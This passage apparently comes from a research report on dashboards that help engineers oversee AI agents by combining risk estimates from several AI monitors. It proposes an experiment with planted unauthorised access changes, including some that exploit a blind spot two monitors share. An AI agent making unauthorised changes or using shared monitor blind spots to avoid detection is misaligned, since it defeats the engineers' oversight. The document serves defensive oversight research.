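| Reviewer, before seeing the monitors | 20% | Too few cases | Agent's log |

> Why they differ: C found no approval for this folder. The others did not check the approval records.
>
> Combined estimate: 25% if C's evidence overlaps fully with the log, 85% if it is separate. Both are above 10%.
>
> [Pause agent] [Let it run] [I can't judge this case]

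The combined estimates use the pooling rules described earlier. A and B count as one source, with a corrected estimate of 5%. The log-odds average of this 5% and the reviewer's 20% is about 10%, the best estimate from the log alone. If C's evidence is separate, the Bayesian formula combines this 10% with C's corrected estimate of 50% to give 85%. If the evidence overlaps fully, the two are averaged in log-odds instead, which gives 25%.

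C's record covers only 30 cases, so the true rate for such reports could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Even at a third, the combined estimates would be 19% and 74%, and pausing would still be the better choice. The engineer can pause the agent and ask the folder's owner about the approval. The line explaining the conflict may be the most useful part of the screen, because it points to a check that could settle the case.

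That line should come from a record of what each assessor examined, because an AI-written account of the disagreement could sound convincing and still be wrong. Similarly, the screening AI in London sometimes flagged the right woman but marked the wrong area.

Grouping A and B as copies of one model matters more as the number of copies grows. If every assessor counted separately, the log-odds average of the corrected figures would be 14%. With nine copies instead of two, the average would fall to 7%, and the engineer would let the agent run even though the risk was at least 25%.

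The answer "I can't judge this case" also has to stay separate from the probabilities, both for the engineer and on the reviewer's form, so that the software never counts it as 50%. The company needs a default for when the engineer can't judge. The dashboard could follow the combined estimate, which here means a pause, and send the case to a colleague.

The better layout takes longer to read, and it could make engineers more confident without making them more accurate, as the new interface did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Engineers may also settle on a figure between the two combined estimates, although any figure between 25% and 85% leads to the same decision here.

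### How well supported is each recommendation?

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment varied the feature itself, though it did so by showing forecast charts to members of the public. "Inferred" means that related experiments point towards the recommendation. "Untested" means only that none of the experiments described here varied the feature.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
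| Show the combined estimate and the separate ones together | Tested | In Yang and colleagues' study, people who saw only one display gave different advice |
| Make further estimates free to view | Tested | In Matzen and colleagues' study, a one-cent charge led to worse decisions |
| Don't show a range alone | Tested | In Zou and colleagues' study, intervals hid the pattern of the forecasts |
| Print the action threshold | Inferred | Sarma and colleagues' participants acted at 31% instead of 20% |
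| Give monitors with a shared origin one row | Inferred | *Striking a Balance* found a benefit from grouping, but by value |
| Show each assessor's record | Inferred | People adjust to advisers' accuracy, but not enough |
| Give the reason for the conflict | Inferred | A dissenting AI with reasons reduced acceptance of wrong verdicts |
| Offer a separate "can't judge" answer | Inferred | Many survey answers of 50% mean "I don't know" |
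| Print the base rate | Untested | People often ignore it when they combine estimates |
| Use the whole layout together | Untested | Each part may help less when the screen is full |

People make too little use of monitors' track records even when they can see them, so a better dashboard shows the records and also uses them to correct the combined estimate automatically.

Labeling two monitors "same model" may not be enough either, since people can treat dependent sources as independent even after learning that they should not. This mistake is harder to make if the dashboard puts the two monitors in one row and counts them once in the combined estimate.

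### An experiment to settle the main choice

The most important open question is whether overseers decide best when they see only a combined estimate, the separate estimates as well, or both with context. To test this, several companies could jointly recruit 240 people who already review alerts about AI agents and randomly assign 80 to each display. All three displays would show the action threshold and include an "I can't judge this case" option. Only the third would add the base rate, track records, shared origins and the reason for any conflict.

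Each participant would judge the same 100 access changes from a test environment. Engineers who did not build the monitors would plant ten unauthorised changes and confirm that the other 90 were authorised. The companies would then run real monitors on all 100, because invented risk estimates could easily favour one display.

The cases should include both unauthorised and harmless changes that only one monitor flags. Without the harmless ones, any display that drew attention to a lone warning would appear to work. Some planted changes should also exploit a blind spot that two monitors share.

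Participants would know that about 10% of the changes were unauthorised and that missing one was four times as bad as pausing the agent, so they should pause when the probability that a change is unauthorised is above 25%. They would estimate that probability before deciding whether to pause. The researchers would record misses, false alarms, calibration, the time taken and how often participants chose "I can't judge". They should also ask participants how confident they are, to find out whether a display raises confidence without improving decisions.

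The main measure would be the total penalty, with one unit for every pause and four for every miss. If people's miss rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, then with 80 people per display the researchers would have roughly an 88% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in miss rates between two displays. Correcting for comparisons among three displays would lower that chance somewhat.

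The researchers should also calculate how well the combined estimate would have done if it had made every decision by itself. If none of the three groups did better, a new screen would be less useful than automatically acting on the combined estimate and sending people only the cases where they may know something it leaves out.

The winning display would then need a trial in ordinary work, because radiologists flag far more mammograms in studies where cancer is common than in real screening, and engineers may behave similarly. A company could plant one unauthorised change among every 50 that its reviewers handle. A reviewer who handles 500 changes a month would see ten planted ones, as many as in the laboratory test, but spread over weeks of mostly harmless alerts.
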